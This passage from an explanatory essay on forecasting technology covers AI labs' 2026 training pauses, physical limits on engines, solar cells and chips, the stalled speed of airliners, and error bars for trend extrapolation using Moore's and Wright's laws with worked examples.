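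Amodei announced the longest delay on 30 November, when he said Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the decision. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

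UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic during the pause in pretraining and will make up some of the lost time. But the company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves could slow its model development for longer than the pause does. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't yet rule out.

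So far, the pauses show up clearly only as lost calendar time:

- **OpenAI, August.** The two weeks were about 4% of a year, and the largest run waited longer. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the pause covered only one kind of training.
- **OpenAI, September.** The 11 days were about 3% of a year. Even if all progress at the company had stopped during both pauses, a measure that would have gained 100 points over the year would have gained about 93, and ordinary differences between one model and the next could hide a gap that small.
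- **Anthropic, from November.** Six weeks are about 12% of a year. As of early December 2026 the delay is still running, so any effect on performance would appear only in models released in 2027.

The letter and the essays didn't stop any training by themselves, though Amodei's first essay came before Anthropic's delay and may have made the delay easier to announce. Because of Trump's refusal, any further pauses are up to the companies for now. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. A forecaster should therefore watch for a law that binds every leading American company and for any agreement with China.

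She should also treat a delay differently from a halt. Suppose she gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 if work continues, and her estimate rises by about five percentage points for each extra year of work. If every company lost six weeks, her forecast would fall by only about 0.6 points. If she instead sees a 15% chance of a lasting international halt, which would lower the chance of arrival by 2040 to 10%, her forecast becomes 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 10%, or 52.5%.

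## Measuring the distance to physical limits

Unlike a company's pause or a government's ban, a physical limit can't be reversed, so a forecaster needs to know how much improvement physics still allows. This headroom is the ratio of the physical limit to the best performance reached so far. If the best engine could become at most twice as efficient, its headroom is 2.

Some published limits are laws of nature that apply to every possible machine. Many others apply only to one type of design or mark the point where customers stop paying for further improvement.

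### Laws, designs and costs

The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that no engine can turn all of its heat into work. The largest share it can convert is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the temperature of the heat source and *T*c that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 600°C and releases heat at 27°C can convert at most 1 − 300/873, or about 66%, whatever its design. Engineers can raise this limit by building engines that withstand higher temperatures.

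The German physicist Albert Betz published a similar limit for wind turbines in 1919. A turbine that took all the energy out of the wind would stop the air, and no more could get through. The best compromise captures 16/27 of the energy, or 59.3%. Good turbines reach 75–80% of that at their peak, so their efficiency could rise by a factor of only about 1.3, and a forecast that it will double is wrong. But manufacturers have made each turbine far more powerful by lengthening the blades, because blades twice as long sweep four times the area. A technology near its limit on one measure may still improve on others.

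The efficiency limit of a solar cell depends on its design. An ordinary cell has a single junction, the layer where light frees electrons. Light with too little energy passes through it, and any energy beyond what is needed to free an electron is lost as heat. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the largest share of sunlight that such a cell could convert to electricity, which later work put at 33.7%. For silicon the practical limit is about 29.4%, and PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* gives 28.13% for the best silicon cell from LONGi, a Chinese manufacturer. That leaves headroom of less than a factor of 1.05.

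Engineers can exceed this limit by stacking two junctions that absorb different colours, so a forecaster who took it for a law of nature would wrongly conclude that solar cells had almost stopped improving. In July 2026, LONGi (2026) announced a stacked cell that converts 35.5% of sunlight into electricity, and gave the limit for that design as 43%. With an unlimited number of layers, the limit in ordinary sunlight is about 69%. Cost is the main obstacle to adding layers. Cells with three or more layers have powered satellites for decades but are too expensive for most roofs.

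One physical limit on computing depends on how the computer is designed. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. A circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 erases information whenever it outputs 0, because the output doesn't show which inputs produced it. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a computer could avoid Landauer's minimum by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Researchers have built small circuits of this kind that operate at 4 degrees above absolute zero, but Markov reports that they don't seem to work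 at large sizes.

Markov also describes a limit that chip makers got around. They print circuits with light, and a standard formula gives the width of the smallest spot that a lens can focus. For the lasers they used, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, this is about 69 nanometres. They nevertheless printed features of 45, 22 and eventually 14 nanometres. The formula was correct, but they didn't need a focused spot because they could distort the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape.

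### Turning headroom into years

If performance doubles at a steady pace, the time left before it reaches the limit is

years left = doubling time × log₂(headroom).

The base-2 logarithm of the headroom is the number of doublings left before the limit. A 200-fold headroom allows about 7.6 doublings, so a technology that doubles every 2.5 years would reach the limit in about 19 years.

Mistakes about the limit matter less here than mistakes about the pace. If the headroom is 400, the estimate rises by one doubling time, to about 22 years. If the doubling time is five years, the estimate doubles to 38 years. The formula also assumes that progress continues at full speed until it reaches the limit. Progress usually slows before then, so the result is the longest the trend could last at its current pace.

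### How far computer chips can go

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient the standard type of chip could ever become. Such a chip uses most of its energy to switch transistors and charge the wires between them. A transistor needs roughly ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and one arithmetic operation switches about 30 to 3,000 transistors. Ho and colleagues also estimated ranges for the length and voltage of the wires, then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and combined them. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, which are very imprecise but sufficient for some AI work.

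Nvidia's H100, one of the best AI chips at the time, managed about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so the 16-bit limit is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieved. Efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in 2.7 × log₂ 207 ≈ 21 years, around 2044. Ho and colleagues were uncertain about the limit by a factor of five in either direction, which moves the date by about six years either way.

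Newer chips have used up some of this headroom. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on Nvidia's best data-centre chip in 2016, 1.28 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. The B200 therefore has a headroom of about 130. Over the eight years, energy per operation fell by about 31% a year, so efficiency doubled every 1.9 years. At that pace, chips would reach the limit around 2037. But most of the gain came before 2020. Efficiency has since doubled only every 2.6 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit around 2042.

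Headroom also depends on the measure chosen. Nvidia rates the B200 at four times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, rather than 16 times. Its headroom for 4-bit work is therefore a factor of about 500, which allows two more doublings than for 16-bit work, or about five more years.

Other calculations give very different distances. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* pessimistically assumed that every transistor erases a bit in every computation. On that assumption, a processor of the time was only about a thousandfold from Landauer's limit and would have reached it in less than 18 years at the old pace of one doubling every 1.57 years. By contrast, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times below the thermodynamic limit, enough for at least 170 years of doublings at the 2.7-year pace. Markov found a similar spread in 2014. Two bounds from basic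 physics gave Moore's law another 150 and 600 years, while the chip industry expected only 10 to 20. The nearest defensible limit is the most useful to a forecaster, because the distant ones come too late to affect the forecast.

Ho and colleagues' limit is the most useful of these for chips like today's, but it would not apply to every computer. They assumed digital chips that lose their stored charge at each step and keep memory separate from arithmetic. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that conventional progress is stalling, after the energy per operation fell by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s. It proposes brain-inspired chips that combine memory with computation and use both analog and digital signals. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes chips that compute with physical effects that ordinary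 circuits suppress. Both papers advocate new hardware, which is a reason to stress the problems with existing chips. If the proposed chips work at scale, they could exceed Ho and colleagues' limit, as stacked solar cells exceeded the limit for single-junction cells, but nobody can yet say when or at what cost.

Cost also determines when the energy limit starts to matter. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more energy-efficient, computing would become only about 11 times cheaper.

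### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The history of travel speed shows that a trend can stop long before it reaches a physical limit. Chuck Yeager flew at about 1,130 km/h in 1947, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 27,400 km/h in April 1961. Between those flights, the record doubled roughly every three years. If it had continued at that rate, people would have reached the speed of light, the physical limit, in about 2006.

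In an article of May 1961, the engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine extended a steepening curve of speeds and predicted "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The mailing-list post *STINE* reproduces the passage. According to another post, *PREDICTION*, he treated life expectancy the same way and concluded that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Sullivan (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, quotes a milder version, in which the curve as it stood around 1970 implied that people would reach Jupiter by 2000.

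The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h in 1969, and nobody has gone much faster since. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, attributes the halt mainly to money. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in the agency's first three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within about five years. On The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes a chart on which George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic, projected that people could travel at the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases in speed resumed, a condition Kelly called a "big if."

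Airliners stopped getting faster even further from their limit. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900, so cruising speed had doubled about every 15 years. The practical ceiling for flights between two places on Earth is about 28,000 km/h, the speed at which a vehicle goes into orbit. The headroom in 1958 was a factor of about 31. By the formula, speeds could have kept rising for another 75 years, but airliners today still cruise at about 900 km/h.

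Engineers at the time had some reason to distrust predictions of a plateau. In a 1967 passage quoted in *Conservatives*, the aeronautical engineer F. H. Clauser complained that his colleagues kept wrongly imagining "a natural barrier ahead". Airliner speeds had already levelled off by then, though not because of a natural barrier.

According to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026), aircraft makers in the 1960s assumed that most long-haul flights would be supersonic. But air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Even with heavy subsidies from both governments, a return ticket cost $7,000 (nearly twice that in today's money). Airlines retired it in 2003.

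Noise was the other problem. An aircraft that flies faster than sound drags a shock wave behind it, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US Air Force flew jets repeatedly over Oklahoma City to show that the booms were harmless. The booms broke windows and turned the public against supersonic flight. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, which left ocean crossings as the main market for any supersonic airliner. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) links the ban to opinion surveys about noise.

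The legal limit on supersonic flight over land may now change. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the agency did not publish its proposal until July 2026. Under the proposal, aircraft could fly at any speed over land if the boom's pressure on the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with Concorde's peak of 1.94, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*. The FAA must also write rules for noise at takeoff and landing, and Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that it aims to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring the change, and that summer the bill was waiting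 in the Senate.

In 2025, Boom Supersonic showed with a small test aircraft that the sonic boom can be kept from reaching the ground. At the right height and speed, the air bends the shock wave back upwards. But this depends on the weather and works only up to about 1.3 times the speed of sound, so flights over land would be about 50% faster than now. Boom has reported 130 orders and preorders, and its chief executive has spoken of $100 tickets, but it has not yet built an airliner. The new rule would remove the legal obstacle but would not lower the cost of fuel.

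### The brain, and barriers nobody has found

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics forbids human-level intelligence in a small object that uses little energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the brain as orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI, but the size of the gap depends on how much computing the brain does. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumes 10¹⁸ operations a second, which makes the brain about 18,000 times as efficient as a B200. If so, the brain exceeds Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit for conventional chips, even for 4-bit work. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed such estimates for Open Philanthropy in 2020. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. On that estimate, the brain would be only about 20 times as efficient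 as a B200, and a single B200 could already do as many operations a second.

AI developers don't need to match the brain's efficiency, because a data centre can draw millions of times as much power. They need a method that produces intelligence, and the brain's existence isn't evidence that today's methods will. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but people who copied their flapping wings failed, and centuries of watching birds didn't reveal when the first aeroplane would be built. The brain doesn't set an upper limit on intelligence either, because it had to be made of living cells and fit through the birth canal.

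Carlini, a computer-security researcher, argues that no known law prevents language models from improving much further. People sometimes compare the models to towers or hot-air balloons, which can keep rising but never reach the Moon. He replies that physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail. Instead of identifying such a law for language models, critics have named tasks they believed the models could never do, and several times the models have then done them. Carlini made this mistake himself when he thought that models trained to predict the next word would never write more than a few coherent paragraphs.

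Carlini also gives a counterargument. Anyone who claims that people can build a machine better than humans at everything must show that it is possible, and can't just demand proof that it is impossible. Developers could run out of data, computing power or money, or meet an obstacle nobody has thought of. Carlini expects something fundamental to get in the way eventually, though he admits he has no idea what. He therefore considered both human-level AI within three years and a five-year plateau possible when he wrote in March 2025.

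The lack of a proof that a technology is impossible is only weak evidence that it will succeed. No known law rules out a fusion power plant or an HIV vaccine, and neither exists yet. Suppose a forecaster gives language models a 50% chance of ever reaching human-level AI. If they can reach it, nobody will find a law against it. If they can't, there might still be an 80% chance that nobody would have identified the obstacle by now. Learning that nobody has found one should therefore raise her estimate only to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%.

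But the same reasoning applies to critics who are sure that language models have a ceiling but can't say where it is. Carlini asks them to write down now a specific task that would change their minds if a model did it. Supporters could likewise write down what they would count as a lack of progress.

Even a proven limit on language models would apply only to that design. Physics ruled out packing a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, as Carlini notes, but engineers avoided that limit by inventing the transistor.

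### Power, chips and data

The supply of electricity, chips and data will probably constrain AI long before chips approach their energy limit. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. Chips that double in efficiency every 2.6 years can do about 1.3 times as much computation per joule each year. If growth continues at these rates and training runs don't take longer, their power use will have to triple every year. Starting from a run that draws one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, a single run would need the entire electricity supply of the United States, about 490 gigawatts on average, in less than six years.

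In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each resource would allow by 2030:

| Resource | Central estimate, relative to GPT-4 | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 10,000 times | 1–5 gigawatts at one site, or up to 45 gigawatts spread over several |
| Chips | about 45,000 times | about 100 million chips as fast as an H100 |
| Data | about 100,000 times | text, plus images, video and sound |

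The estimate for each resource has a wide range, spanning at least a factor of ten. At fourfold growth a year, the power and data limits are less than two years apart. A developer who solved the power problem would therefore soon run short of chips.

These limits restrict how fast training computation can grow, so reaching one need not stop progress. Power companies can build more plants and chip makers can build more factories, but both take years. Training computation would then grow only as fast as construction allowed, instead of fourfold a year, even if spending could keep rising.

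Data may be the easiest of the three limits to get around. Epoch AI put the public stock of human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. But that limit assumes models learn mainly from human writing. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model attempt hard problems and then trained it on the attempts that gave the right answer. Developers can generate more of this data by spending more on computing. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so the shortage of human data could last longer in other kinds of work.

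## Extending a measured trend, with error bars

To estimate how long a technology's headroom will last, a forecaster needs a rate of improvement. She usually gets it by extending a performance trend, the record of one measure of a technology over time. Two simple rules describe how such trends tend to continue, and researchers have tested how accurate the rules' forecasts are.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

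In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. If *p*₀ is the cost today and μ is the yearly change in its natural logarithm, the cost after *t* years is

*p* = *p*₀ × e^(μ*t*).

When μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves roughly every seven years. Logarithms are convenient because they turn a steady percentage fall into a straight line on a chart.

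The other rule, Wright's law, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing. Under it, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Solar panels are the usual example, with prices falling about 20% per doubling according to Our World in Data (2024).

The two rules give the same forecast whenever cumulative output grows at a steady percentage rate. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and each doubling takes three years, then cost falls about 7.2% a year. A chart of cost against time can't show whether the passing years or the extra units caused the fall. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit Devendra Sahal with pointing this out in 1979. They compared the two rules on 51 products and found them about equally accurate, because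 the output of most products had grown smoothly and exponentially. Wright's law had an advantage in this test because they gave it the true future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

If annual output stops growing, Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts. Suppose factories in the same example keep making as many units each year as they do now. Cumulative output then doubles in about five years and doubles again in about ten more. After those fifteen years, cost would be 64% of today's under Wright's law and 33% under Moore's law.

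The choice between them matters most to a government thinking of subsidising a technology to make it cheaper, because the subsidy will do that only if making more units causes the cost to fall. The American wartime records suggest that it does, but that experience accounts for only about half of the fall. Lafond and colleagues also cite research by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially, as Moore's law would suggest, even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

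Estimates of the fall per doubling also depend on whose output a researcher counts. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) estimate that the cost of an installed solar plant falls 34% per doubling worldwide. Their regional estimates range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. Europe already had many solar plants by 2010, so its capacity has doubled fewer times since then, while the panels it imported from China kept getting cheaper. European builders therefore probably did not learn three times as fast as Brazilian ones.

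### Log cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast from Moore's law is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is the previous year's, plus a constant drift μ, plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Forecasters more often fit a straight line to the record and extend it. If a shortage of materials lifts a price 20% above that line, they assume the price will return to the line the next year. In a random walk, the price resumes its fall from the higher level, so each shock has a permanent effect and uncertainty grows with time. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

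The forecaster has to estimate two numbers from a record of *m* yearly changes in log cost. The drift is the average change:

μ = (last *y* − first *y*) / *m*.

The noise, *K*, is the typical distance of a yearly change from that average:

*K*² = sum of (change − μ)² / (*m* − 1).

Suppose the last five changes were −0.05, −0.20, −0.10, +0.05 and −0.20. They add up to −0.50, so the drift, which is their average, is −0.10. The squared distances from the drift add up to 0.045. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives noise of about 0.11. The drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record, so one unusual year at either end can distort it badly.

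The central forecast for τ years ahead is today's log cost plus μτ. It can be wrong because new shocks will accumulate, which adds *K*²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift will also be slightly off, typically by *K*/√*m* a year, and that mistake is repeated every year of the forecast. It adds *K*²τ²/*m*. Together:

variance of the error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

Future shocks cause most of the forecast error over a few years, but error in the estimated drift matters more once the forecast horizon is longer than the data record.

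The size of the noise is also an estimate, so the true errors are somewhat more spread out than a normal distribution implies. Farmer and Lafond therefore used Student's *t* distribution, which assigns a higher probability to large errors. For a record of *m* changes, the expected squared error rises by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 1.12 for 20 changes but 2 for five.

### A worked example

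Suppose a forecaster has 20 yearly changes in log cost, with a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15, and wants to forecast the cost ten years ahead. The central forecast is that log cost will change by 10 × −0.10 = −1.00, which puts the cost at e⁻¹, or 37%, of today's. The bracket in the formula is 10 + 100/20 = 15, so the typical error is 0.15 × √15, or about 0.58. One such error in either direction gives changes in log cost of −1.58 and −0.42, which put the cost at 21% and 66% of today's.

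The true cost should fall inside that range about two times in three. The technology has about a 5% chance of being more expensive in ten years than it is now, and about a 70% chance of costing half as much or less. The same calculation gives the chance of reaching a target by a certain date.

The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, and for a forecaster with only five yearly changes.

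| Years ahead | Central forecast, % of today's cost | Range with 20 changes | Range with 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78–106% | 77–107% |
| 5 | 61% | 42–88% | 38–97% |
| 10 | 37% | 21–66% | 16–84% |
| 20 | 14% | 5–35% | 3–61% |

A short record makes a forecast for next year only slightly worse, but it makes a forecast for twenty years ahead much worse. A longer record helps, but even an endless one would narrow the ten-year range only to 23–59%.

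These ranges are too narrow for most real technologies, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Shocks then reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond assumed that each year's shock includes a fraction θ of the previous year's new disturbance. The variance of the error becomes *K*² × *A*\*/(1 + θ²), where

*A*\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

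If θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. With θ at 0.63, the value they chose, the 15 in the example becomes about 27. The central forecast stays at 37%, but the range widens to 17–80%, and the chance that the cost will be higher than it is today doubles to about one in ten.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data up to that date, then comparing the forecast with what happened. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. At each possible date, they used the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

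The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as the corrected formula implies. Without the correction, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. After Farmer and Lafond scaled each error by its expected size, errors for transistors, beer and polystyrene followed roughly the same distribution. Longer records made the forecasts more accurate, as expected if drifts are fairly stable. At the longest horizons, costs fell slightly less than forecast, but up to 11 years ahead the difference could have been chance.

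This is strong evidence that forecasters can estimate their own likely error, but the test was in some ways easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors they were trying to explain, whereas averaging the values for the individual technologies gave only 0.25. Still, the test could have failed, because a single value of θ had to fit the errors at 20 horizons.

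The choice of technologies is a bigger concern. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, was among the 13 they dropped. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972 and stops there, just before the oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material. The results therefore apply to technologies that will keep improving, and a forecaster can't be sure that hers will.

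Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. The noise was typically about three quarters of the yearly fall in log cost, plus 0.02. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and noise of 0.24, compared with −0.02 and 0.02 for American milk. A forecaster whose record is too short to estimate the noise reliably could start from this relationship.

### What solar prices have done since

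Farmer and Lafond then used their method to forecast the future cost of solar modules, which are panels without their mounting and wiring. Modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes, then applied the corrected formula. Their central forecast for 2030 works out to about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, and they gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

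For 2026, the same numbers give a central forecast of about $0.22 and a one-sigma range of $0.09 to $0.53. The benchmark price for modules exported from China was $0.106 on 17 November 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). In Europe, the cheapest common type averaged $0.128 in September, according to PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026). American prices in general have risen roughly 40% since 2013, so these prices equal about $0.08 and $0.09 in 2013 dollars.

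Module prices fell by about 16% a year instead of 9.5%, and reached the level that the central forecast had projected for the mid-2030s. Farmer and Lafond's distribution gave a 10–15% chance that modules would be this cheap by now. That outcome is not unlikely enough to reject the method, but anyone who had planned around the central forecast would have been badly wrong.

The comparison is also rougher than it looks, because buyers in different countries pay different prices and no single series measures the whole period in the same way. The long series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and, from 2010, tracks the price of modules sold in Europe.

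Prices can also fall faster than manufacturing costs. Dardour and colleagues report that fierce competition among Chinese manufacturers cut module prices by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024. Some of that fall probably came out of the manufacturers' profits. In the first quarter of 2026, prices rose 5–14% as Chinese factories cut production, and pv magazine's *Rise in solar module prices comes to a halt* (2026) reports that prices then levelled off. A forecaster who put the recent fall into the formula without adjusting it could overestimate how fast modules will get cheaper.

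### Models compared with experts

Instead of extending a trend, forecasters can ask people who know the technology. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' estimates of future costs, with ranges of uncertainty, from earlier studies, and used Moore's law and Wright's law to make forecasts from various past years. They then compared all the forecasts with costs in 2019.

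The models' ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it. But both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng, Verdolini and their co-authors think the likely reason is that policies, social pressure and markets had changed the whole energy sector. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, they caution that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. Because all six technologies benefited from the same policies, their results count as far fewer than six independent tests.

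Costs tended to fall slightly less than Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts predicted. So a forecaster shouldn't routinely adjust for faster progress just because solar and batteries did better than expected.

Experts also erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, as an example of how vested interests, among other things, can bias expert opinion. Experts forecasting solar costs may instead have felt pressure to be cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years.

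Experts' ranges are a more consistent problem. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that the true value has too often fallen outside the range experts gave. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. A forecaster who consults experts could compare their range with the trend model's and ask for specific reasons if theirs is much narrower. They may have good ones, such as a factory already under construction, which wouldn't appear in any cost record.

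### How often trends jump

A random walk with modest yearly shocks makes a sudden leap very unlikely. Katja Grace and colleagues looked for such leaps in 38 historical trends for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). They measured the size of each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a machine had been improving by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years' progress in five, a leap of 95 years.

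Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. For instance, nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of a message by about 2,000 years' worth.

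These shares are closer to an upper limit than a base rate because Grace and colleagues specifically looked for jumps, collecting about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies (24%), although a reader questioned how he had sorted them.

The data are less helpful for estimating how likely a jump is within a forecaster's horizon. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, which would mean about a 1% chance of one in ten years. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so if a modern technology gets a new data point every year, the chance would be about 13% in ten years. The two rates differ partly because some of the trends run for centuries with very few measurements. The higher figure may be too high for an ordinary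 trend because of how AI Impacts chose its cases.

How often large jumps appear also depends on what is measured. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, 11 had a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. None of the six trends in how well a product did its main job had one that large. Engineers can build one enormous ship by sacrificing other qualities, but it is harder to make a product suddenly much better at everything its users want. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since Grace and colleagues found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper. Six trends are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason to prefer measures close to what users pay for.

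Whether some trends jumped depends on the curve a researcher expects them to follow. The weight of British warships jumped several times if the expected trend was exponential or linear, but not at all by this standard if it was a steepening curve. Some trends also changed speed after a jump. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries current without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After a discovery in 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, so the drift estimated from earlier data would no longer have been useful for forecasting.

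### Ways to be misled by a trend

The error formula is reliable only if the forecaster chose the measure and the record fairly and the conditions behind the trend continue. She can check for four problems before using the formula.

A trend can mislead when somebody chose the measure after seeing the results. Solar module prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, but the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell only 14%, from $50 to $43 per megawatt-hour, according to Dardour and colleagues. Modules and inverters made up only about a third of the cost of a plant in 2025, and the rest was mostly labour, other equipment and paperwork. Someone could therefore choose module prices to show fast progress or electricity costs to show a slowdown. Forecasters should choose the measure their question is about before they look at any charts.

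A trend can also attract attention because it happens to look smooth. Suppose the true noise of a technology is 0.15. The noise estimated from a record of five changes has about a 2% chance of being 0.05 or less. Someone who searches fifty such records should expect to find about one that looks this predictable, and its error bars would be at most a third of the correct width. Comparing the estimate with the noise of similar technologies would reveal the problem. Moore's law for transistors became famous because it lasted, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical trend will last.

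Changes in effort, such as the 18-fold growth in research behind the transistor trend, are harder to notice because they don't appear in the record. A forecaster who expects spending or output to grow more slowly than it did during the recorded period should reduce the drift or use Wright's law with her own forecast of output.

Finally, the formula allows costs to fall forever, even when a floor is near. Farmer and Lafond give the example of electricity from coal. Fuel is about 40% of its cost, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend for well over a century. Even if every other cost fell to zero, the electricity could get only about 60% cheaper unless power stations burned coal more efficiently. In the worked example, suppose that raw materials are 30% of today's cost and won't get cheaper. The central forecast of 37% is still possible, but the trend would reach the floor about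 two years after that. The bottom of the range, 21%, is impossible because it is below the floor. The forecaster should split the cost into the part that can fall and the part that can't, and apply the trend only to the first.

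## Putting a date on something never built

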